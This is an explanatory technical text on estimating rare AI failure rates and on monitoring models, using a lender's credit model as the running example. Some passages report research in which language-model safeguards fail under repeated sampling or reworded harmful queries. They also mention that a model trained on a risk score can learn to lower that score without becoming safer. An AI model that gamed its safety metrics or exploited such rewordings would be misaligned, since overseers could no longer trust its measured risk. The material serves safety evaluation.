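| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
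| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1 |

A test run with no failures hardly distinguishes a model that will fail 100 times from one that will fail once. The lender would need three million tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Measuring a rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10 percent would take about 100 million tests, because the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of tests and p is the failure rate.

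The tests must also be independent. If the lender makes 1,000 test applications by copying 100 real ones with trivial changes, and each copy passes or fails with its original, the lender has effectively run 100 tests, and the limit is 3 percent.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests more of the inputs that are likely to fail, then gives each of them less weight to correct for this. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use, q(x) its probability in the test, and F(x) equal 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

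P(failure) = E[F(x) · p(x)/q(x)], with x drawn from q.

Suppose one application in 10,000 has a certain combination of traits, and the lender's model fails on a tenth of those applications and on no others. The true failure rate is then one in 100,000, and 1,000 ordinary tests would almost certainly find no failures. The lender instead gives half of its 1,000 test applications the combination. Each of these 500 has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of them fail, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 14 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about five million tests to be as precise.

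The method depends on guessing well where the failures are. If the test leaves out some failing inputs, the estimate is too low, and the lender cannot tell. If the test includes them only occasionally, the estimate becomes erratic. In the example, each of the 500 other applications has a weight of about 2, so a single unexpected failure among them would raise the estimate by 0.002, to about 200 times its previous value.

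*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a query a thousand times and then answer it. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful queries. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each query, 74 percent of the queries got at least one harmful answer.

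If a model answers a million queries a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one harmful answer a day on average. To estimate such small probabilities, Angell and colleagues draw answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

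### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting approaches the failures in stages, so it needs no initial guess about where they are. It does need a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure. The method sets a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₘ, the last of which marks failure, and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ Lₘ | score ≥ Lₘ₋₁).

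In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a model produce an extremely long response, which wastes computing power. In one run, they estimated the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 6,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 random prompts, a tenth of which produced responses of at least 492 tokens. They kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that took the response below 492 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the new set representative of all prompts that reach the threshold.

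A tenth of the new set reached 1,022 tokens, and a tenth of the set after that reached 2,243. In the fourth set, 23.3 percent reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

or about one prompt in 4,300. The run took 3,700 responses. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced, on average, less than one response that long.

Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with direct sampling in four cases where the probability was large enough to measure with both methods. In each case, the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95 percent interval from direct sampling. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. Splitting also depends on scores rising as inputs get closer to a failure. If only one exact input triggers a fault and similar inputs score no higher than others, the intermediate thresholds do not guide the search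 towards it.

### Estimating rare outputs from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general task low probability estimation. Given a model M, a precisely defined distribution D of inputs and a yes/no property C of the output, the task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

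Wu and Hilton compared methods on small transformer language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code, and the rare event was the model predicting one particular token next. They ran the models on 4.3 billion random inputs to obtain reference probabilities and chose events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, usually too few for the event to occur even once in ordinary sampling.

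Importance sampling did best. Activation extrapolation, the alternative, works without searching for inputs that cause the event. One version records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real activations into more than four billion artificial ones. The method then calculates what share of these would produce the rare token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

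Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't have to find a failing input, because finding one can be infeasible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into a code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied multilevel splitting to activations, using the same small transformers and range of probabilities. The score is the rare token's lead over the strongest other token, which is negative for ordinary inputs and reaches zero when the model predicts the rare token. The method starts with activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, then raises the required lead in stages. It can change activations by arbitrarily small amounts,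 whereas prompts can change only by whole tokens.

The best estimator depended on how much underestimates counted relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu's method had little overall bias, but its errors varied widely from token to token. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, so it did best when underestimates counted more. When an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor counted equally, splitting did best on the one- and four-layer models and about as well as recombination on the two-layer model.

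For example, Wu and Hilton score an estimate by

(true value / estimate) − ln(true value / estimate) − 1.

On this measure, an estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might want underestimates penalized more heavily, while one who has to investigate every warning might prefer equal penalties.

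Importance sampling did worse in this comparison than in Wu and Hilton's. It often found no input that caused the rarest events, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates, including the zeros, with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which a developer who needs the estimate doesn't have.

Parulekar and Liu's method may reach some activations that no input could produce, and a poorly fitted starting distribution biases the result. They describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than guaranteed limits, and they have not tested it on large models.

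### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures in a large deployment from a small test that may contain none. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities indicate how fast the risk of failure grows with the number of queries.

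The method converts each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, shows that the maximum of many random values tends to follow one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S is almost a straight line at high scores:

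log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues assume this type and estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores. In a deployment of n queries, the highest score should be near the one that a single query in n exceeds. They therefore set S(ψ) = 1/n, which gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and convert this score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

As a simplified example with only two points, suppose 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 0.001. The last two rows below are forecasts.

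| Query | Elicitation probability p | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | 5.18 | −1.65 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 3.89 | −1.36 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by about 0.29, which multiplies −ln p by three quarters. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have a failure probability of about 0.02. The forecast magnifies small errors in the test. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a failure probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast would fall from 0.02 to less than 0.006.

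Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured how likely a model was to produce one fixed harmful sentence or a keyword in it, because they could calculate that probability without sampling thousands of answers. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so its forecasts depended mostly on typical queries.

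The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst query's elicitation probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, while the baseline's forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time. Of the misuse forecasts made from 900 test queries for deployments of 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten.

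The following table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since most of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off.

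The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

Later tests gave mixed results. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of each of 7,725 reworded harmful queries, then used the estimates for 30 percent of them to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate but required little extrapolation, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first.

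In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that any prompt in a set would produce a reply beginning with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

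Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast assumes the line stays straight far beyond the test scores and the test set includes the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. They built an experiment in which the test set usually lacked such queries. Optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 would contain about three. When the test set contains none, the line is fitted only to milder prompts and the forecast is too low.

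They address this by training the model until its highest risks are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst risks. But a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

The lender's model always gives the same forecast for the same application, so an elicitation probability would be either 0 or 1. The lender would need a continuous score instead, such as the change in the forecast when debt rises. It could then fit a line to the applications that come closest to failing, after checking that the trend is linear for this score.

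### When deployment differs from the test

All these estimates assume that the inputs in use resemble those in the test, or at least that the proportions of different kinds of input are known. Suppose the lender advertises in the invoicing app, and the combination of traits that used to appear in one application in 10,000 now appears in one in 100. The failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Among 100,000 loans a year, that means 100 failures instead of the one originally estimated.

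If the lender knows the new proportions, it can correct the estimate without running more tests. Each test application with the combination now has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the same 50 failures give an estimate of 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.001.

The lender can also adjust the limit from a clean test when the mix of applications changes. If no kind of application becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold, so the limit becomes 3k/n. If self-employed borrowers with new accounts grow from 2 to 10 percent of loans, k is 5, provided no type of borrower within that group grows faster than the group as a whole. The limit from 1,000 clean tests then rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. If a kind of applicant was absent before, k has no upper limit and the clean tests give no assurance.

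How often a language model shows a given behavior in testing can depend heavily on which prompts are sampled. Eshra and colleagues drew random prompts from two artificial distributions and found that Nemotron Nano 9B v2 produced at least 20,000 tokens 54.5 percent of the time on one and 0.9 percent on the other. They warn that neither figure estimates how often this happens in ordinary use.

The wording of a query can also affect how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful queries without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one query, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst of 25 new versions, so a test that included only the original would have missed nearly all of the risk.

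Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast during deployment. This works less well when people adapt to the model. If a loan applicant discovers that reporting more debt lowers their predicted risk of default, others may do the same, and a failure that was rare in past applications can quickly become common.

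## Flagging risky inputs while the model runs

A run-time monitor scores each loan application as it arrives, before the outcome is known, so that the lender can pass suspicious ones to a loan officer. The lender can't identify these applications from an estimate of how often the model fails. The checks below are ordered roughly from the least demanding and easiest to explain to the most demanding.

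### Checks on the input and its setting

The simplest monitor checks each input value against a rule. For example, the lender can stop an application with a negative income. Such rules also catch faults in the software around the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a program that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. The lender's equivalent would be an app that sends monthly income in the field for annual income. A monthly income may pass as a valid annual income, so the lender also needs rules about combinations of values, such as the ratio of income to rent.

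The limits can come from the training data, but narrow limits on many inputs cause many false alarms. If the lender flagged the most extreme 1 percent of values on each of 30 independent numerical inputs, it would flag 26 percent of ordinary applications (1 − 0.99³⁰).

The next check is whether the model is working under the conditions its developers designed it for, which engineers call the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues point out that a Chinese traffic sign lies outside this domain for a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may never have learned to recognise it. If the lender's domain covers only applications from its own website, a one-line rule will flag every freelancer who applies through the invoicing app, but it will miss the 2,000 self-employed borrowers with new accounts who already apply through the website.

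### Scores from the model's own output

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes computes a number zⱼ for each class j, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these,

MSP(x) = max over j of pⱼ,

and a low value is a warning. The energy score uses the same logits without converting them to probabilities:

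log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A low energy score is again a warning (some papers reverse the sign). Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the MSP unchanged but lowers the energy score by 3, so the energy score can flag inputs that give every class a low logit.

### Distance from the training data

Other scores measure how far an input lies from the training examples. They usually compare features h, the activations in the network's last hidden layer, instead of raw inputs. The Mahalanobis distance, which also appears in mechanistic anomaly detection, becomes

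min over j of √((h − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μⱼ)),

where μⱼ is the average of the training features for class j and Σ is as before. The nearest-neighbour distance is

‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖,

where h₍ₖ₎ belongs to the k-th closest training example. It needs no assumption about the shape of the data.

Suppose the lender's model is a network with one logit for repayment and one for default. Its features are income and loan size, which are measured in standard deviations from the average and have a correlation of 0.8. The lender has 100,000 past borrowers, whose features are normally distributed. For simplicity, we treat them as one class when calculating distances. Applicants A and B want equally large loans, but A has a high income and B has a low one.

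| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income, loan size | +2, +2 | −2, +2 |
| Logits for repayment, default | 4, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Energy score | 4.05 | 1.05 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Distance to the 100th nearest borrower | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Both applicants are a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average borrower. Unlike the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the Mahalanobis distance distinguishes between them, because it takes into account that income and loan size normally rise together.

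None of these scores is well suited to finding the lender's bad slice. For a credit model, the MSP adds little information beyond the forecast. It is 0.95 for a forecast of 5 percent and 0.5 for a forecast of 50 percent, so a threshold on it would flag risky borrowers whether or not their forecasts were wrong. The distances could also miss the slice, because a self-employed borrower with a new account may match many past borrowers on the form's other 28 answers.

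### Disagreement among several models

The lender can also train several models with different seeds and samples of the data, then flag applications on which their forecasts differ. Let H be the entropy of a forecast, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The total uncertainty of the group of models then splits into two parts:

H(average forecast) = average of H(each forecast) + disagreement.

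If two models both forecast a default risk of 50 percent, they don't disagree, and the uncertainty is about the borrower. If one forecasts 0 percent and the other 100 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but all the uncertainty comes from the models' disagreement.

This score is most likely to find the bad slice if the cause is a lack of data, because the models may then generalise differently. But if every model only adds up separate effects, or if the link between traits and risk has changed since training, the models may agree on a wrong forecast.

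### Refusing the least certain cases

Selective prediction means using the model's answer only when a warning score s is at or below a threshold τ. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = P(s(X) ≤ τ)

selective risk = P(error | s(X) ≤ τ).

A stricter threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the error rate among accepted cases, provided that the score ranks errors above correct answers.

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured this trade-off on a classifier that mislabeled 7.1 percent of 10,000 small test photographs. The target was an error rate of at most 5 percent among accepted images. Using the entropy of its softmax probabilities as the score, the classifier accepted 84.8 percent of the images and mislabeled 2.05 percent of those. The 1,518 refused images contained about 534 of the 708 errors, so a person would have to check nearly three images for each error avoided.

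The actual error rate was well below the target because Gogulapati required statistical proof from a separate set of 1,000 labelled images. The procedure accepts a threshold only if the upper confidence limit on its error rate is at most 5 percent. It also corrects for examining 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so even a threshold with no observed errors needs at least 171 accepted images to qualify. With only 250 labelled images, the MSP and entropy still met the target, but a distance score could not. The proof assumes that future images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

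### Setting the threshold from costs

If a review costs c and prevents a loss of m whenever the model would have failed, it is worthwhile when

P(preventable failure | score) > c/m.

An unexpected default costs the lender as much as 50 reviews, so an application is worth reviewing if its chance of unexpected default is at least 2 percent. In the bad slice, the rate of unexpected default is 10 percent, so a set of flagged applications is worth reviewing if at least a fifth of them come from that slice.

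The earlier detector, with an AUROC of about 0.82, shows how much the threshold matters. The last column gives the yearly saving from prevented defaults minus the cost of all reviews, in units of the cost of one review.

| Other borrowers flagged | Slice loans flagged | Defaults prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 (5%) | 710 | 71 | −2,060 |
| 980 (1%) | 290 | 29 | 180 |
| 490 (0.5%) | 190 | 19 | 270 |
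| 98 (0.1%) | 70 | 7 | 182 |

A false alarm rate of 5 percent loses the lender money, because sound applications outnumber those in the slice by 49 to 1. The best threshold saves only the cost of 270 reviews a year, while reviewing the whole slice, once the lender has found it, saves the cost of 8,000. A general risk score is most useful for failures that nobody has identified yet.

### Conformal prediction

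Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate for any score and any data distribution. Suppose the lender computes scores for 99 ordinary applications and uses the 95th smallest as its threshold. A new ordinary application's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5 percent of the time.

The same argument gives error margins for a forecast. If the 95th smallest of 99 past errors in a house-price model is $30,000, the next price will fall within $30,000 of its forecast at least 95 percent of the time.

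The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one source and generally fails when the data shift. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. In the lender's data, 95.8 percent of borrowers repay, so predicting "repaid" for everyone would meet the 95 percent guarantee overall but be right only 85 percent of the time in the bad slice. A limit on false alarms also does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

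### Unusual features are not the same as a new distribution

Many of these scores come from research on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the scores measure something other than whether an input is OOD. A distance shows whether an input has unusual features, and the MSP shows whether the model is unsure which known class to choose. An input from a new source can have ordinary features and a confident prediction, so both scores can miss it.

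In the simplest demonstration, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95 percent accuracy. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not rewarded the network for telling dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely.

Li and colleagues also divided the errors of the Mahalanobis distance by cause, using four networks trained on ImageNet. They first trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ordinary images from those of OOD images, though a real monitor would not have the OOD images to train on. They attribute the classifier's remaining errors to indistinguishable features and call them irreducible, though a non-linear classifier might reduce them. They then recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the feature-space directions that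 worked best for the OOD images in question. The resulting gain in AUROC, more than 10 percentage points on average, measures the harm done by irrelevant features. But the best directions for one set of OOD images worked badly for others, so nobody can choose them in advance.

The MSP also did poorly. On average over 14 networks and three OOD data sets, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of ordinary images also accepted 66.5 percent of OOD images. Ordinary photographs that showed several objects often looked suspicious, because more than one label was correct. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reports the same overlap in a network trained on handwritten digits, which gave some pictures of clothing very low uncertainty.

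The usual remedies helped only in places:

- **Combining distance with the MSP** improved detection on some data sets and not on others.
- **Using larger networks** reduced the problem slowly. In the largest one tested, indistinguishable features still caused an error of over 5 percent on the hardest data set.
- **Training for uncertainty on sample outliers** improved detection of most new classes but cost more than 10 percent in accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones.
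- **Adding an "other" class** worked when its examples resembled the later OOD inputs. A network that had cups and skyscrapers as "other" recognised bottles but not hamsters.
- **Measuring disagreement between models** has a more basic flaw. With unlimited training data, the models would all agree, yet OOD inputs would still exist.

Estimating the probability density of the training data measures how likely an input is among ordinary inputs, but not among out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Suppose ordinary inputs are normally distributed around 0 and OOD inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among ordinary inputs. But 2 is about 7 times as likely among OOD inputs as among ordinary ones, and −2 is about 400 times less likely. A monitor cannot distinguish these cases without some information about where the OOD inputs lie.

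### Catching errors instead of novelty

An operator may not care where an input came from if the model handles it correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject wrong predictions and accept right ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector in 54 combinations of data set and network. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also got some ordinary images wrong. When the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. Six real monitors ranked differently at detecting OOD images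 than at catching errors, so a good result at OOD detection is weak evidence that a monitor will catch errors.

The simple scores look better by this standard. In Gogulapati's experiment, the MSP separated wrong from right predictions with an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.822 for a distance score. Adding the distance to the MSP and entropy lowered the AUROC to 0.881. The experiment used one network on one data set, without any shift, but *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier work and also finds that elaborate scores rarely beat the simple ones at detecting errors.

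Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why distance often adds little to the MSP. Training separates the classes in feature space, and an ordinary distance mostly measures that separation, which the MSP already reflects. They therefore remove the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measure the nearest-neighbour distance in the remaining directions, using only training examples of the predicted class. Combining this distance with the MSP matched or improved the AUROC in 379 of 385 tests under distribution shift. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as drawings of familiar objects, and small where the MSP already worked well.

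This reply to Li and colleagues changes what one should measure, but it can't give the model information it lacks. A network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks misclassifies every dog, so failing to flag the dogs means failing to flag errors. In a similar test, a network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks.

The lender cannot judge forecasts one loan at a time, so it has to evaluate a monitor on groups of loans. It could sort last year's loans by the monitor's score, divide them into tenths, and compare actual with predicted defaults in each. If the score is useful, the defaults beyond those predicted would fall mostly in the highest-scoring tenths.

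### Uncertainty alone misses errors in regression

Models that predict a quantity, such as a house price, can be wrong when their estimated uncertainty is low, too. In *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Anirudh and colleagues, 2023), a network learned a simple curve from points that covered only part of the curve's range. In one stretch without training points, the predictions drifted away from the curve, but the estimated uncertainty was low. Thiagarajan and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient to identify failures.

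They add a second score, using a network that predicts from comparisons. To price a new house x, the network receives a known house r, called the anchor, and the difference x − r. Repeating this with many anchors gives a range of predictions, and their spread measures uncertainty. The second score reverses the roles. It makes the new house the anchor, predicts the prices of known houses, and records the largest error:

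max over r of |yᵣ − F(x, r − x)|,

where yᵣ is the known price and F is the network. The method needs no price for the new house. It places an input in the highest risk group only if both scores are high.

One test trained a model on Boston house prices, leaving out homes between the 30th and 60th price percentiles. Of the homes that DEUP, an uncertainty-based method, placed in its two safest groups, 11.5 percent were in the fifth with the largest errors. PAGER reduced this to 6.3 percent, while random grouping would give 20 percent. When the training data instead lacked the most expensive 30 percent of homes, DEUP's rate was already low, at 2.1 percent. PAGER's faster version reached 1.1 percent and its slower version 2.3 percent, so the second score does not always help.

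### Monitors for landing aircraft

The European aviation regulator's guidance distinguishes between monitoring a model's input, output and internal representation, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). Dario, Chenevier and colleagues compared three monitors on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026).

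The first monitor checked operating conditions, such as whether the aircraft was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4 degrees of its centreline. The second compared four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, with their usual ranges in training. The third flagged detections whose final-layer activations fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

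The researchers tested all three on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. The table gives results per 1,000 images. Its last column, calculated from the others, shows how many errors would be caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
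|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Activations | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But the combination rejected 41 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors, or 82. Only the activation monitor did much better than chance on its own.

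The image monitor was more useful on deliberately degraded images, though partly because it rejected nearly all of them. Under light random noise, it rejected more than 99 percent of the images, although the network was wrong on only 32 percent. The activation monitor caught only about an eighth of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct results to be used in safety-critical systems.

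### Monitors for robots

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on robots that follow written instructions for tasks such as putting dishes in a cabinet. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The results below are for OpenVLA, a model that completed 51 percent of its runs in a simulator.

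| Detector | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the model's output | 0.513 | 0.491 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.670 | 0.513 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.758 | 0.639 |
| SAFE-MLP, a classifier of failed runs | 0.823 | 0.775 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.852 | 0.834 |

On new tasks, eight of the older detectors scored below 0.55. A new task changes the activations whether or not the robot succeeds, so distance from past runs is a poor sign of failure.

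Hide-and-Seek, the researchers' own method, learns from runs labelled only as successes or failures. A failed run looks mostly normal until something goes wrong, such as the robot losing its grip. Training therefore pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in successful runs, without treating every moment of the failed run as a mistake. The distance-based detectors also had access to failed runs, so Hide-and-Seek's advantage probably comes from learning directly which activity precedes failure. The advantage was smaller with another robot model on new tasks in a second simulator, where Hide-and-Seek scored 0.713 and the nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.704.

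Park and colleagues used conformal prediction on successful runs to set the alarm thresholds, limiting false alarms to 15 to 25 percent of such runs. That limit may not hold on new tasks, because it is doubtful that runs on those tasks are exchangeable with the ones used to set the thresholds.

The lender could copy this approach by training a second model on past loans to predict where defaults exceed the forecast. The lender would have to wait 12 months for the outcomes, and the second model could learn only from failures that had already happened. The second model would also score each application separately. If the share of self-employed borrowers with new accounts rises from 2 to 10 percent, each application may look the same as before, and only comparing whole batches will reveal the change.

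## Testing whether incoming data have changed

If self-employed borrowers with new accounts grow from 2 to 6 percent of the lender's loans, unexpected defaults rise from 200 to 600 a year. The lender won't see those defaults for 12 months, but it can see the change in its applications within days. A drift test compares recent inputs with a reference sample, a fixed set of earlier data, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much.

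### Choosing the reference, the window and the features

The reference sample should come from a period for which the lender has checked that the model worked. If the lender monitors anything the model computes, held-out loans are a safer reference than training loans, because a model usually fits its training examples better than it fits new ones. If applications vary with the season, the lender should compare December with earlier Decembers.

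Comparing each month's data only with the previous month's can miss slow change. Suppose the slice's share of loans grows by a third of a percentage point a month, tripling over a year. With 8,333 loans a month, each monthly increase is at most about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

The window is the set of recent cases tested together. A longer window can reveal smaller changes but delays the alarm. The choice of features matters just as much. In the table below, the slice grows from 2 to 6 percent and all other groups shrink in proportion. The last two columns give the size of the change, measured in standard errors.

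| Share monitored | Before | After | One day (400 loans) | One month (8,333 loans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 20% | 23.3% | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| New account | 10% | 13.7% | 2.4 | 11 |
| Both | 2% | 6% | 5.7 | 26 |

The lender can detect the change in a day by counting cases with this combination, but it has to know to count them. The obvious slices to count are those where the model did badly in the search before release. The model's own forecasts are a weak signal of the change. They are 5 percent for the slice and about 4 percent for everyone else, so the average forecast rises only from 4.00 to 4.04 percent.

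### The population stability index

Credit analysts usually measure change with the population stability index (PSI). They divide a variable into B bins and compare the share of recent cases in each bin, pⱼ, with the share of reference cases, qⱼ:

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

The index is zero if all the shares match and positive otherwise. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index and its customary thresholds to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. Under these thresholds, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may require rebuilding the model. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that analysts use the thresholds without considering how often they lead to false alarms or missed changes.

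For the lender, the two bins are the slice and everyone else:

(0.06 − 0.02) ln(0.06/0.02) + (0.94 − 0.98) ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.046.

This is less than half the first warning level of 0.10. PSI would not reach that level until the slice made up about 8.6 percent of loans, by which point it would produce 860 unexpected defaults a year. Monitoring the two features separately gives even lower values, 0.006 for self-employment and 0.013 for new accounts.

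But the mix has changed by far more than chance would explain. If a batch of n loans comes from the reference distribution, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. With two bins, it would then exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, but for a month of the lender's loans it is about 380.

PSI can also trigger an alarm over a harmless change. Suppose an advertising campaign raises the share of salaried borrowers with old accounts from 30 to 55 percent, all other groups shrink in proportion, and the model is right about these salaried borrowers. PSI is then 0.26, high enough to suggest rebuilding the model. But unexpected defaults fall from 200 to about 130 a year, because the bad slice has shrunk along with the other groups.

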